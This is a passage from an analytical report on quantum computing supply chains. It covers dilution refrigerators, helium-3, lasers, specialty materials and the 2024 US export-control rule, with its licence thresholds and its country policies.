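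Delivery times are moderate. CNAS found that they average six to nine months among the leading suppliers, and Bluefors advertises some preconfigured research systems as ready for results in four months. A sudden rise in orders could make waits considerably longer, though capacity is growing. A 2024 extension of the Bluefors plant in Syracuse, New York, was to raise output there by almost 45 percent, according to The Quantum Insider's *Bluefors Opens Expanded U.S. Production Facilities* (2024). On 3 December 2026, Bluefors (2026) announced that DevCo, an investment company, had raised €1.1 billion to back it. That is about five times Bluefors's annual revenue, and a good sign that investors expect this small market to grow.

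Fewer companies operate further down the supply chain. Cryomech, an American company owned by Bluefors, leads in pulse tubes, and the alternatives are Sumitomo in Japan, TransMIT in Germany and Lihan in China. Every pulse tube needs a regenerator, a porous filling that absorbs and releases heat with each pressure wave. Most solids store very little heat near 4 kelvin, so makers use a few unusual compounds. According to CNAS, Toshiba does almost all the processing of one of them, holmium copper, and Konoshima Chemical, also Japanese, is the only producer of two others. The holmium comes mainly from mines in China and Russia. Cryomech also buys parts for its compressors from a Japanese supplier.

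A Japanese chemical company may therefore be a tighter choke point than the Finnish company that sells the refrigerator. But the same compounds are used in coolers for photon detectors and other equipment that runs far above millikelvin temperatures, so a government that withheld them would also hurt many buyers it did not mean to target. China has some leverage over the whole supply chain because it is a source of holmium.

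### Where helium-3 comes from

Natural helium is almost entirely helium-4, with about two parts per million of helium-3. The usable supply of helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that nuclear powers use in their weapons. Half of any quantity of tritium decays into helium-3 in 12.3 years, or about 5.5 percent in the first year, so a kilogram yields only about 400 litres of helium-3 gas in that year. Producers cannot speed up the decay when prices rise. To increase supply, they have to collect helium-3 they had been leaving uncollected, or make more tritium and wait for it to decay.

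In the United States, workers separate helium-3 from weapons tritium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Department of Energy manages the reserve, and CNAS estimates that the gas company Linde distributes 8,000 to 10,000 litres a year. The US government can therefore see who is buying new American helium-3 and decide who gets it. The second Western source opened in 2022. Laurentis Energy Partners, a subsidiary of an Ontario power company, collects helium-3 from tritium that builds up in heavy-water reactors, and the French company Air Liquide sells it. CNAS estimates that this source supplies 5,000 to 10,000 litres a year.

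Russia also produces helium-3, but its exports have been erratic since 2008, and PostQuantum's *Quantum Systems Integration* describes them as effectively shut out of Western markets since 2022. There seems to be no good public count of world supply. PostQuantum cites an estimate from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, of 22,000 to 30,000 litres a year, against demand of at least 40,000. The demand figure may be too high, because the estimate relies on data from a gas supplier and includes demand from experimental fusion research. Croot and colleagues give a world supply of only around 10,000 litres a year "for many years", a figure that probably predates the Canadian source.

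Estimates of how much helium-3 one refrigerator needs agree more closely. *Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Photonic Technologies* (2026) gives about 18 litres for a typical machine. Croot and colleagues give about 20 litres for each dilution unit (the largest refrigerators have more than one), and CNAS gives 10 to 100 litres. At CNAS's price of $2,500 to $3,000 a litre, 20 litres costs $50,000 to $60,000. The gas takes 6 to 12 months to arrive, which can be longer than the wait for the refrigerator.

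A refrigerator circulates the same helium-3 indefinitely unless it leaks, so cutting off a country's supply would limit the refrigerators it could add but would not stop the ones it already has. American production alone could fill 400 to 500 ordinary refrigerators a year if all of it went to them, but the gas is also in demand for other uses, chiefly neutron detectors that look for smuggled nuclear material, as well as medical imaging and physics research. Even so, Constanza Vidal Bustamante, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told ChinaTalk that supply should be adequate for the next few years. CNAS estimates that gas recovered from old neutron detectors could cover American quantum demand for close to a decade.

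Denying China helium-3 would also be difficult because it has other sources. Its nuclear weapons program and two Canadian-designed heavy-water reactors give it a supply of tritium, which decays into helium-3, and Russia has helium-3 to sell. Denial would work better against a country without either source.

### A million qubits

People worry about a future shortage of helium-3. Machines that could break encryption or do valuable chemistry may need a million physical qubits or more, and CNAS estimates that today's best refrigerators can each hold about 1,000. At that capacity, a million-qubit machine would need about 1,000 refrigerators, and multiplying that number by the helium-3 in each one gives a first estimate of demand.

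1. A million qubits at 1,000 per refrigerator take 1,000 refrigerators. Bluefors has delivered some 1,700 systems in its whole history, and not all of those were dilution refrigerators.
2. Croot and colleagues credit IBM's thousand-qubit system with about 25 qubits per litre of helium-3, which means 40 litres per refrigerator. A thousand of them need 40,000 litres.
3. That is four to five years of American supply, or 16 to 22 months of world supply at the Lowy Institute's estimate.
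4. At current prices the gas would cost $100 million to $120 million.

At 20 litres per refrigerator, the total halves to 20,000 litres, and CNAS's full range of 10 to 100 litres gives 10,000 to 100,000 litres. A national programme could afford this if the price did not rise when one buyer took more than the world makes in a year. Obtaining that much helium-3 would be harder than paying for it, and some designs would need even more. *Superconducting qubits in the millions* (2024) estimates that one scientifically interesting simulation of interacting electrons would take 5.2 million physical qubits and just under two days. By the same calculation, at 40 litres per refrigerator, that machine would need more than 200,000 litres.

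CNAS itself says a machine with millions of qubits would need "dozens or even hundreds" of refrigerators. To fit even a million qubits into that many, each refrigerator would have to hold between a few thousand and tens of thousands, well above the report's figure for current equipment. In *Energy and physical resource impacts of quantum computing merit greater attention*, McCollum, Bhanja and colleagues also seem to expect improvement, since they think a year of American helium-3 production might cover a small number of large superconducting machines. At today's ratio, it would cover a quarter of one.

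The multiplication is also unreliable because, without good links between them, a thousand refrigerators would give the buyer a thousand small computers instead of one large one. Qubits in different refrigerators have to exchange quantum states, and superconducting qubits do this with single microwave photons, which thermal noise overwhelms at room temperature. The link therefore has to be as cold as the refrigerators, or a converter has to turn the microwave photon into an optical one that can travel through ordinary fibre. Researchers have run a 30-metre cold link between two qubits in separate refrigerators, but the converters are still immature.

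Heat limits how many qubits each refrigerator can hold. Each qubit needs three or four signal channels, so a thousand qubits can require several thousand wires from room temperature down towards the chip, and every wire conducts some heat. If the mixing chamber can remove 25 millionths of a watt, each of a thousand qubits can add at most 25 billionths of a watt, including the heat from its wiring. Engineers could shorten the wires by moving the control electronics inside the refrigerator, but Croot and colleagues estimate that electronics for about a thousand qubits might give off 25 watts. That is roughly ten times what the 4-kelvin stage can handle, so the refrigerator would need another pulse tube or some other source of cooling.

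One giant refrigerator would avoid the links, but it would have to fit through the building's doors, and the floor would have to bear its weight. The first of Bluefors's large KIDE refrigerators, built for IBM, weighed 5.7 tons. Croot and colleagues add that larger units have not so far cost less per unit of cooling. Each pulse tube draws 10 to 15 kilowatts, so a thousand refrigerators with two or three pulse tubes each would draw 20 to 45 megawatts, comparable to the 20,000-chip AI cluster described earlier. Repairing a refrigerator means warming it up and cooling it again, which takes about 40 hours according to Yerushalmi, so in an installation of a thousand, some would nearly always be out of service.

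Manufacturers are therefore changing the design. Engadget's *Quantum computers can get colder than deep space* reported in October 2026 that IBM has a modular system that runs below 15 millikelvin. Bluefors planned the first multi-module delivery of its own modular system for late 2026, according to Ur Rehman's *Bluefors Launches Modular Cryogenic Platform for Scalable Quantum Systems*. Running at a higher temperature also provides more cooling from the same flow of helium-3. Cooling power rises with the square of temperature, so a mixing chamber at 40 millikelvin removes four times as much heat as one at 20. But by the formula above, the same change raises the chance of a thermal error in a 5-gigahertz qubit from about six in a million to about one in 400, so designers can warm the wiring and amplifiers more easily than the qubits.

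### The Moon, magnets and warmer qubits

One proposed answer to the shortage is to mine helium-3 on the Moon, where the solar wind has been depositing it in the soil for billions of years. In September 2025 Bluefors agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres a year from 2028 to 2037 from Interlune, an American start-up that plans to mine it there. The full 10,000 litres would match or exceed what the United States now distributes in a year. Interlune (2025) says it plans to increase the world's supply tenfold by the early 2030s.

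Ten thousand litres of helium-3 weighs only about 1.3 kilograms, so transporting it to Earth would be easier than extracting it. Lunar soil contains about ten parts per billion of helium-3, so a year's delivery would mean processing more than 100,000 tonnes of soil with machinery that nobody has yet operated on the Moon. The US Department of Energy has been more cautious, agreeing to buy three litres by 2029, worth less than $10,000 at today's price. CNAS calls the economics highly speculative. The Bluefors agreement is better evidence that the largest buyer is worried about supply than that it will receive helium-3 from the Moon.

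Other researchers are trying to do without helium-3. The most developed alternative is magnetic cooling. A magnetic field lines up the atoms in a suitable solid, which releases heat, and the apparatus carries that heat away. The operator then isolates the solid and removes the field, and the atoms absorb heat as they fall back into disorder. Each piece of material cools only in bursts, so continuous cooling needs several units taking turns. The solids used so far also conduct heat poorly (New Atlas, *New supercool alloy could take the heat off helium-3*), which makes it hard to cool anything attached to them.

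In early 2026 Chinese researchers reported an alloy of europium, cobalt and aluminium that conducts heat about as well as a metal. A module built with it reached 106 millikelvin with no moving parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China develops new ultra-cold alloy that can reach -273°C without helium*. The article concludes that China is ahead of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had asked for helium-3-free refrigerators less than two weeks earlier. That overstates the result, because a 5-gigahertz qubit at 106 millikelvin would be in the wrong state about 9 percent of the time. The module could replace an intermediate stage of a refrigerator but not yet the coldest one. China also dominates the refining of rare earths, including europium, so buyers who no longer needed helium-3 could come to depend on China instead.

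Savitsky (2026), in *As helium-3 runs scarce, researchers seek new ways to chill quantum computers*, describes two further approaches, electronic coolers built into the chip and cooling with light-emitting diodes, and expects that hybrids of several methods may prevail. The alternative to new cooling methods is to build qubits that tolerate more heat. Diraq, an Australian maker of silicon-spin qubits, says in *Scaling Quantum While Avoiding Energy Crises* that its qubits work at about 100 times the temperature of millikelvin systems, which would put them near 1 kelvin. McCollum and colleagues note that a machine needs little or no helium-3 above 1 to 2 kelvin. If such qubits perform well enough in large numbers, one of the two modalities that now depend on dilution refrigerators will no longer need them.

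### Compared with lithography machines

Only ASML sells EUV machines, so the Dutch government can cut off the supply by itself. To do the same for dilution refrigerators, the governments of Finland, Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States would all have to agree to restrict sales. Finland is the most important of them because of Bluefors's market share, but a research group that needs two or three refrigerators doesn't need to buy from the market leader.

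The gap in accumulated know-how is wider, because EUV took decades to develop. Physicists built the first dilution refrigerators in the 1960s and published their methods. Bluefors grew from a two-man start-up to supplying most of the world market in under twenty years, and it took its KIDE refrigerator from concept to production in less than two years, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Bluefors Taps into Global Demand for Cryogenics in Quantum Computing*. Building a refrigerator that runs reliably for months is still a craft, and Yerushalmi said it takes decades to get good at it. But he also thought the West lacks the kind of lead in quantum manufacturing that it has in semiconductors.

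EUV lithography machines and dilution refrigerators both rely on few suppliers. ASML depends on Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers, and both companies spent many years developing these parts with ASML specifically for EUV. The refrigerator's scarce parts, such as regenerator compounds and pulse tubes, are mostly made for the wider cryogenics market, so a new refrigerator maker can often buy them if they aren't on a control list.

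India is a fair test of how hard the refrigerator is to copy, because it has good physicists and no established maker. In September 2026 a company called Zero mK India signed a contract with the country's defence research agency to develop one. Rajendra Singh, a physicist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told Business Standard (*Keeping quantum cool*) that India has the ability and that part of the difficulty is low demand, since no company can survive on selling five refrigerators. He also listed precise machining, low-noise amplifiers and imported helium-3 as obstacles. A government willing to pay for a small production run can overcome most of these difficulties. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies were announcing their own refrigerators within about two years.

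The two machines also do different jobs. A lithography machine makes thousands of chips, so denying a buyer one machine also denies it all the chips that machine would have made. A dilution refrigerator houses one processor, or part of one, and a laboratory can use it to test new chips for years. Denying refrigerators is therefore closer to denying individual AI chips, and it has the most effect on a buyer that wants a great many. No buyer wants that many yet, and the refrigerators that a million-qubit machine would need are still at the design stage in every country.

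## Lasers, optical materials and enriched isotopes

Three of the five modalities work without dilution refrigerators, so a government that wants to hold back every kind of quantum computer must also control something else, ideally a part that every modality needs and few companies make. The best guide to such parts is a table in the CNAS report by Constanza Vidal Bustamante and John Burke, which rates how much each modality depends on optics, cooling and special materials. The table includes a sixth modality, colour centres, whose qubits are atom-sized defects in a diamond that absorb and emit light.

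| Modality | Lasers and optics | Cryogenic cooling | Special materials and fabrication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral atoms | Core | Limited or unnecessary | Supporting |
| Trapped ions | Core | Limited or unnecessary | Supporting |
| Photonic | Core | Core, but without helium-3 | Core |
| Superconducting | Supporting | Core | Core |
| Silicon spin | Supporting | Core | Core |
| Colour centres | Core | Limited or unnecessary | Core |

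None of the three categories is core for all six modalities. Optics and special materials come closest, at four modalities each, but both categories are broad. A photonic machine needs very transparent optical chips, a superconducting one needs clean metal films, and a colour-centre machine needs diamond. Withholding diamond would stop only the colour-centre machine. Lasers are similarly specialised, because a laser that works on one kind of atom is usually the wrong colour for another.

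### Why atoms need so many lasers

An atom absorbs light only at certain frequencies, which depend on the gaps between its energy levels. Rubidium, a common choice for neutral-atom computers, absorbs infrared light at about 384 trillion cycles per second, and it responds strongly only within a band about 6 million cycles per second wide. The laser therefore has to stay within about one part in 60 million of that frequency for as long as the machine runs. A typical machine uses lasers for five jobs.

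1. Cooling. The operator tunes a laser slightly below the atom's frequency. An atom moving towards the beam meets the light waves more often, which brings the light into tune, so the atom mostly absorbs light that slows it down. Each particle of light changes a rubidium atom's speed by about 6 millimetres per second. At room temperature the atom moves at about 270 metres per second, so stopping it takes some 45,000 of them.
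2. Repumping. Sooner or later the atom drops into a level that the cooling light doesn't affect. A second laser puts it back.
3. Trapping. A strong beam of another colour, split into hundreds or thousands of bright spots, holds one atom in each spot.
4. Calculation. Usually two more lasers together lift an atom to a very high energy level. The atom swells, and its presence stops a neighbour from making the same jump, which lets the two qubits affect each other.
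5. Readout. Laser light makes the atoms in one state glow, and a camera records which ones did.

A trapped-ion machine holds ions in place with electric fields, but it still uses lasers to strip an electron from each atom and cool the resulting ion. Lasers usually also operate on the ion and read its state.

Each colour typically needs its own chain of equipment, with a seed laser that sets the frequency, an amplifier, a frequency converter, modulators and delivery optics. According to CNAS, these parts often cost tens of thousands of dollars each, even a small multicolour system can cost more than a million dollars, and one processor may need dozens of separate laser channels.

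A developer can sometimes avoid a difficult laser colour by choosing a different atom. IonQ, an American company, built its early machines around ytterbium ions, which need ultraviolet light, and later turned to barium, which works with visible light. NKT Photonics' *Next-generation lasers for quantum computing* announced three prototype laser systems for the barium machines. Changing atoms means replacing much of the optical equipment, but a ban on one type of laser would give a company a reason to do it.

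### PreciLasers and the laser market

Few companies make lasers of this quality. CNAS names TOPTICA in Germany, Hamamatsu in Japan and a few European specialists as the dominant suppliers of the purest and most stable lasers. Hamamatsu has owned the Danish company NKT Photonics since 2024, and the two have agreed with Yaqumo, a developer of neutral-atom computers, to build optical systems and a supply chain for such machines, according to NKT Photonics' *New partnership advances photonic systems for quantum computing*. No American company sells the full range of lasers for quantum systems, and Yerushalmi told ChinaTalk that the United States has only two credible suppliers, Vector Atomic and Vescent.

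The success of PreciLasers, a Shanghai company, makes it doubtful that Germany, Japan and Denmark could together deny China good lasers. A team from the state-funded Chinese Academy of Sciences founded PreciLasers in 2017, and it sells fibre lasers, amplifiers and frequency converters. The Chinese government has named it a "Little Giant", a label for specialised manufacturers that can bring substantial state support. CNAS describes its products as nearly identical to those of established Western firms, but cheaper. American executives attributed its rise to subsidies, preferential state purchasing and fast development, possibly helped by reverse engineering.

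PreciLasers also sells to American laboratories. Vidal Bustamante told ChinaTalk that a Chinese laser company, evidently PreciLasers, had become a very important supplier in the United States, and that its lasers were essentially identical to a Danish company's. Universities and companies can claim a tariff exemption for research equipment, so American tariffs add little or nothing to the price. The company also delivers quickly and on schedule, which matters to a laboratory that can't start work without its laser.

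The reverse-engineering allegation is unproven, and some of the executives CNAS interviewed run companies that make quantum components themselves. Burke also works for Beacon Photonics, a start-up that develops optical chips and could benefit from the public funding the report recommends. But for a denial strategy, how PreciLasers learned to make these lasers matters less than its ability to make them. If the Western suppliers stopped selling to Chinese laboratories, the laboratories could get at least part of what they need in Shanghai. China would not gain much by cutting off American customers either, because they could still buy from TOPTICA and NKT, at a higher price.

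American buyers have already lost one supplier without any government restriction. Vixar, in Minnesota, was the only American commercial source of the chip-sized lasers used in compact atomic clocks and sensors. World demand was about 50,000 a year, which CNAS calculates about ten wafers would supply. The sensor and lighting company ams OSRAM bought Vixar in 2018 and then dropped the product to concentrate on lasers for face recognition in phones, which sell in the hundreds of millions.

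### Lithium niobate

Applying a voltage to a lithium niobate crystal changes the speed of light inside it, so a chip made from it can switch light on and off billions of times a second. The crystal can also convert light from one colour to another. Chip designers want it as a film less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick on an insulator, because a thin film confines the light tightly and needs less voltage to switch it.

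According to CNAS, the main suppliers of wafers for such chips are CASTECH and NanoLN in China and Sumitomo Metal Mining and NTT in Japan. *The Supply Chain Chokepoints in Quantum* (Narang and Levine, 2025) estimates that China has 60 to 70 percent of the market for high-quality boules, the raw crystals that manufacturers slice into wafers. The article discloses that Narang is a partner at a fund that invests in quantum companies. A company in Ohio grows raw crystals, and a small foundry in Arizona began processing thin-film wafers in 2025, but the United States has no established commercial-scale production of the wafers themselves.

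China is therefore in the stronger position, and CNAS reports recent restrictions on American customers, citing an interview with an industry executive. Japan could replace some of the lost supply. Narang and Levine estimate that meaningful American capacity would cost $100 million to $300 million, far less than the tens of billions needed for a chip factory. Barium titanate is a partial substitute, and PsiQuantum, an American photonics company, already has chips with barium titanate switches made at a GlobalFoundries plant in New York. China's advantage would probably last a few years if Western governments funded new capacity, and longer if they didn't.

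A country can control exports by foreign companies that manufacture there. AXT, an American company, makes its indium phosphide wafers in China, so China's export controls apply to them. Indium phosphide is used in lasers and light detectors, and AXT and Sumitomo together make almost 80 percent of the world's wafers of it, according to Kitco's *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (2026).

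### Silicon-28, rubidium and diamond

Almost 5 percent of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nuclei behave like tiny magnets and disturb silicon-spin qubits. Developers therefore want silicon that is almost pure silicon-28. Only a few plants, including ones in Russia and South Africa, enrich it on an industrial scale. CNAS estimates American demand at around 10 kilograms a year.

Ten kilograms of silicon-28 is enough for many wafers, because only the top layer of each has to be pure. A layer 100 nanometres thick on a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 16 milligrams, so a kilogram could in principle cover about 60,000 wafers. Factories waste much of the material when they deposit it, but even at 10 percent efficiency a kilogram would cover 6,000. Russia has more leverage over the supply than most Western governments, but a buyer could stockpile enough for years of research before a cut-off.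 The United States could not deny silicon-28 to China, which can buy from Russia and already operates the kind of centrifuge that separates isotopes.

Several other inputs also come from few suppliers and are used in tiny volumes. Russia is a main source of refined rubidium-87, but American demand is less than a kilogram a year. High-power lasers need optical isolators, which protect them from reflections by letting light through in only one direction. The crystals inside come from a few specialised producers, some of them in China and Russia. CNAS estimates that the United States could set up its own production for less than $5 million, about the price of a few laser systems. At that cost, the dependence is hardly a choke point, though a laboratory with no stock could still face a difficult year if supplies stopped.

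Diamond looks more promising for a Western denial strategy. Colour-centre devices need synthetic diamond with very few impurities, and Narang and Levine call Element Six, a British company owned by De Beers, the only proven Western supplier of suitable diamond for quantum memory and sensing. Britain could therefore restrict the main Western source by itself, much as the Netherlands can with lithography machines. But several Chinese companies advertise diamond for quantum research and have approached laboratories in the United States and Europe. CNAS thinks they are probably winning orders that Element Six can't fill. The advertisements don't prove that their diamond is as good, but Chinese researchers clearly have other potential suppliers. Colour centres also matter more for sensors and networks than for the large computers that worry governments most.

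Cho, Kop and Lee (2026), in *Strategic governance of quantum supply chains*, propose scoring quantum inputs on supply risk, substitutability and strategic importance. They list silicon-28, thin-film lithium niobate and electronic-grade diamond among the inputs that have no ready substitute. This list relies on earlier research, because they apply their scoring method in detail only to molybdenum. They are right about each material in its own role, but a government can sometimes choose a different type of machine that doesn't need the material. If it can't get silicon-28, for example, it can fund neutral-atom machines instead.

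Cho and colleagues also cite a study for a NATO research community finding that over 90 percent of high-purity processing for critical quantum components happens outside the alliance. That figure understates the West's capacity, because Japan, one of the most important suppliers of optical materials, is not a NATO member.

### Control electronics

Control electronics come closest to being an input that every modality needs. They generate precisely timed signals that act on superconducting qubits directly and, in atomic machines, switch and shape the laser beams. Narang and Levine point out that all these systems need specialised chips, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the buyer can rearrange after purchase. They add that Asian factories dominate production of the advanced chips. The Hoover Institution lists the Netherlands and Switzerland as makers of complete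 control systems. CNAS did not analyse control electronics in depth, so there is less evidence about them than about lasers or refrigerators.

The United States and its partners could restrict the supply of FPGAs, because American companies design most of them and Taiwan makes many of the best. Doing so would be awkward, because FPGAs also go into mobile-phone networks, radar and medical scanners, and a quantum laboratory needs only a small number. Governments would have to police a very large trade to keep a few circuit boards from Chinese quantum researchers. The same difficulty is likely to affect any other part that all the modalities share, since such parts usually have many uses outside the field as well. Ready-made control systems for quantum computers are easier to single out, but a capable laboratory can build its own from general-purpose chips.

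### Two attempts to measure the dependence

Checking a supply network part by part can miss weaknesses in the network as a whole. To look for such weaknesses, researchers at the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics mapped 160 companies and critical materials in four tiers, from raw materials up to the firms that build quantum processors. They then deleted entries from the map, at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the size of the largest group that stayed connected.

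That group contained about half the network at the start. It shrank to 37 percent after about 25 random deletions, and to 24 percent after about 25 deletions of the best-connected entries. The researchers call the second result a sudden systemic collapse and conclude that the industry is highly vulnerable to targeted disruption.

"Collapse" is too strong. The main group started with half of the 160 entries, or 80, and deleting 25 of those leaves at most 55. The final 24 percent is about 32 or 38 entries, depending on whether it is a share of the surviving network or the original one. So besides the 25 it deleted, the attack cut off about 20 companies or materials. Much of the drop came with the last deletion or two, and a few extra links on the map might have prevented it. The map probably does lack links, since half the entries were outside the main group before the test began and companies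 often keep their suppliers secret.

The deletion test also ignores that customers who lost a supplier would look for another, and that competitors would expand. A government would also find it hard to carry out such an attack, because it would have to stop about 25 major suppliers at once, many of them probably in other countries. The test is better evidence that a few suppliers serve many customers than that anyone could use them to shut down the industry.

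A 2026 survey by industry associations from the United States, Europe, Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea asked 160 companies based in 15 countries about their trade. Goldstuck's *Quantum industry faces cross-border puzzle* reports that 90 percent had suppliers abroad and 74 percent sold abroad. The median company bought from three countries. Respondents most often named the United States, Germany, Britain, Canada and Japan as places both to buy and to sell.

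It is easy to read too much into the 90 percent figure, because it counts a company that buys ordinary vacuum fittings from Germany the same as one that depends on a single foreign laser maker. The survey also had no respondents headquartered in China and excluded universities, which buy much of the equipment. Still, it shows that most of these companies could not quickly do without imports, so licences that delayed trade between allies would hurt the industry the controls are supposed to protect.

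QED-C, the American quantum industry consortium, found in a separate survey that only 34 percent of quantum computing companies operate in a single country. A company with staff in three countries may have to follow three sets of export rules, but it may also be able to choose which country to ship from.

### What many competing designs do to a denial strategy

Around 90 companies build quantum computing hardware. CNAS lists 26 of them as representative, and these work on six modalities in nine countries. AI developers mostly buy the same few kinds of processor, even for very different models, so a single threshold on chips affects nearly all of them. A quantum denial strategy needs a separate list of parts for each modality, and help from a different group of governments for each list. It needs Finland's help to restrict refrigerators, Germany's and Japan's to restrict lasers, and Britain's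 to restrict diamond.

A simple calculation shows how much protection this variety gives the target. Suppose a country funds five modalities, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of producing a useful machine by a certain date. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67 percent

If other governments withhold dilution refrigerators so effectively that superconducting and silicon-spin machines become impossible, three modalities remain. The chance of success is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. The controls have eliminated two-fifths of the country's options but reduced its chance of success by only about a quarter.

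The result is quite different for a country that has bet on one modality. If superconducting machines have a 40 percent chance of success and the other four modalities have 10 percent each, the country's overall chance falls from 61 percent to 27 percent when it loses the refrigerators. China used to be closer to this case. Vidal Bustamante told ChinaTalk in 2026 that China had focused its computing effort mostly on superconducting machines until the previous year or two. Start-ups have since appeared in other modalities, including two neutral-atom companies announced in 2025. They are probably well behind their American competitors, but they have made China less vulnerable to a refrigerator ban.

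These probabilities are made up, and treating them as independent overstates the target country's chances. All the modalities need error correction and experienced engineers, so a country that fails at one is more likely to fail at the others. Controls can also slow a programme without stopping any modality. Discussing what American laboratories would lose under proposals to bar Chinese parts, Yerushalmi said that the wiring assemblies inside dilution refrigerators cost about a tenth as much from Chinese suppliers as from American ones. A laboratory that had to pay ten times as much could run far fewer experiments. A Chinese laboratory that lost a good foreign supplier would have the same problem.

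### Controlling parts for machines that don't exist yet

Controls on today's optical parts may miss the ones that later quantum computers need. Atomic computers currently steer their laser beams with large assemblies of lenses, mirrors and modulators, which people often align by hand. A machine with very many qubits will probably need photonic integrated circuits, chips that do much of the same work in a far smaller space. Yerushalmi told ChinaTalk that nobody has yet made one that scales. In the same discussion, Vidal Bustamante argued that the United States could still lead because "nobody has control over a supply chain that doesn't yet exist". For the same reason, no government can yet use that supply chain to cut off a rival.

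CSIS recommends planning for several futures, including one in which superconducting machines dominate, one in which several modalities coexist, and one in which breakthroughs reduce the need for parts such as dilution refrigerators. Export controls on refrigerators would be valuable in the first and nearly useless in the third. If a government waits to see which future arrives, the target may have its own suppliers by then. Yerushalmi, whose organisation runs a fabrication facility in the United States, said that getting a new photonic chip can take 12 to 18 months there and two weeks in China. Even if that comparison is exaggerated, the West seems unlikely to have an assured lead in these chips.

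In 2025 the Belgian research centre imec made both superconducting and silicon-spin qubits on 300-millimetre wafers, the size that leading chip factories use. If the best qubits come to depend on such production lines, quantum developers will need deposition, etching and inspection tools from the same American, Dutch and Japanese companies that supply makers of AI chips. That would help the governments that already control this equipment. CNAS estimates that a dedicated commercial line would cost at least several hundred million dollars, which few quantum companies could justify today. The existing controls might not work very well for quantum chips, though, because superconducting circuits have much coarser patterns than AI chips and China may be able to make them with older tools it already owns.

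## How quantum controls decide what needs a licence

No single part is essential to every kind of quantum computer, so on 6 September 2024 the US government required export licences for several parts, as well as for the computers themselves. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), created 18 new entries on the US control list. Eleven wholly or partly concern quantum computing, and the others cover metal 3D printing, engine coatings and chipmaking. Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, said that aligning controls with other countries would make it harder for adversaries to develop and use these technologies, according to the American Institute of Physics.

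### What the rule covers

The entries for goods have technical thresholds. The entries for software and know-how depend on the goods they help to develop or make.

| Entry | What it covers | Control threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4A906 | Quantum computers, and qubit chips, control parts and measuring devices specially designed for them | Number of qubits and error rate, in eight bands |
| 3A901 | Control chips for extreme cold | Designed to run at 4.5 K or below |
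| 3A901 | Amplifiers that help read out qubits | Designed to run below 1 K, at 2 to 15 GHz, with a noise figure under 0.015 decibels |
| 3A904 | Refrigerators | At least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 K, for more than 48 hours |
| 3A904 | Two-stage pulse tubes | Able to stay below 4 K, with at least 1.5 W of cooling at or below 4.2 K |
| 3B904 | Cold wafer probers | Test at 4.5 K or below, on wafers of 100 mm or more |
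| 3C907, 3C908, 3C909 | Enriched silicon and germanium, as layers, gases or solids | Less than 0.08% of the unwanted isotopes |
| 3D901, 4D906 | Software for developing or making some of these goods | Depends on the goods |
| 3E901, 4E906 | Know-how for developing or making these goods | Depends on the goods |

Most of these goods are used in or around a dilution refrigerator. Ordinary control chips generally work only down to about −40 °C. BIS expects larger machines to need chips that work near 4 kelvin, so that the chips can sit inside the refrigerator. The amplifiers boost the faint signals that reveal a qubit's state. A noise figure of 0.015 decibels, as usually defined, means that the amplifier adds about as much noise as an object at 1 kelvin. A wafer prober tests qubits while they are still on the wafer, so engineers don't have to cut up the wafer and cool the pieces one at a time.

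The refrigerator threshold, 600 microwatts at 0.1 kelvin, falls among the large commercial models. By the square law described earlier, it corresponds to about 24 microwatts at 0.02 kelvin, which is within the range Croot and colleagues give for a large refrigerator. BIS chose a limit in this range because the weakest refrigerators are mostly used for basic research and the strongest mostly for developing larger quantum computers, though it concedes the distinction is not clear-cut.

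The pulse-tube threshold is similar. Two pulse tubes together remove 2 to 3 watts at around 4 kelvin, or 1 to 1.5 watts each, so the rule covers only the strongest pulse tubes. A refrigerator maker could avoid it by using three weaker pulse tubes instead of two strong ones, but the finished refrigerator would still be subject to its own limit.

For silicon, the unwanted isotope is silicon-29. The material needs a licence only if the producer has removed more than 98 percent of the silicon-29 found in natural silicon. This threshold is probably the easiest to enforce because, as BIS notes, sellers already ship enriched silicon with a certificate of its isotopic content.

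These parts matter mainly to superconducting and silicon-spin machines. The rule has no new entry for lasers, which neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines need. Nguyen (2025) notes in *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?* that older US entries already cover some lasers, optical parts and vacuum equipment, as well as helium-3, but that many kinds of physics laboratory use such equipment. Leaving lasers out of the rule may be sensible, since PreciLasers can already supply Chinese laboratories with good ones. But it means a Chinese programme can reduce its exposure to the 2024 rule by switching to neutral-atom or trapped-ion machines.

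### Where the goods are going

An item above its threshold needs a licence for every foreign country unless an exception applies, such as the one for countries with matching controls. BIS presumes approval for countries in Group A:1. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls On Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, And Quantum Computing Items* (2024) describes this group as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agrees by consensus which arms and dual-use goods its members should control. According to Beck's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor* (2024), the presumption also covers two further country groups. The difference affects Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, which are in one of those two groups but not in Wassenaar.

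BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications for exports to China, Russia and other states on two lists of countries of concern. It reviews applications for all other countries case by case, assessing whether the export might add to the military potential of a listed state or destabilise the region it is going to. BIS expected the whole rule, including the parts on 3D printing and chipmaking, to produce about 800 extra filings.

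China thus faces a stricter policy on quantum goods than on many AI chips. The H200 and similar chips have had case-by-case review since January 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). A Chinese company has a better chance of getting a licence for an H200, which it could put to work within days, than for a controlled quantum computer that has no practical use.

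### The eight bands for computers

The computer entry combines two measurements. One is the number of physical qubits, not logical ones, that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". A qubit is fully controlled if the operator can calibrate it, set its starting state, perform gates on it and read it out. Qubits are connected if the machine can perform a gate between any two of them, directly or through other qubits. They are working if they perform to the system's specification.

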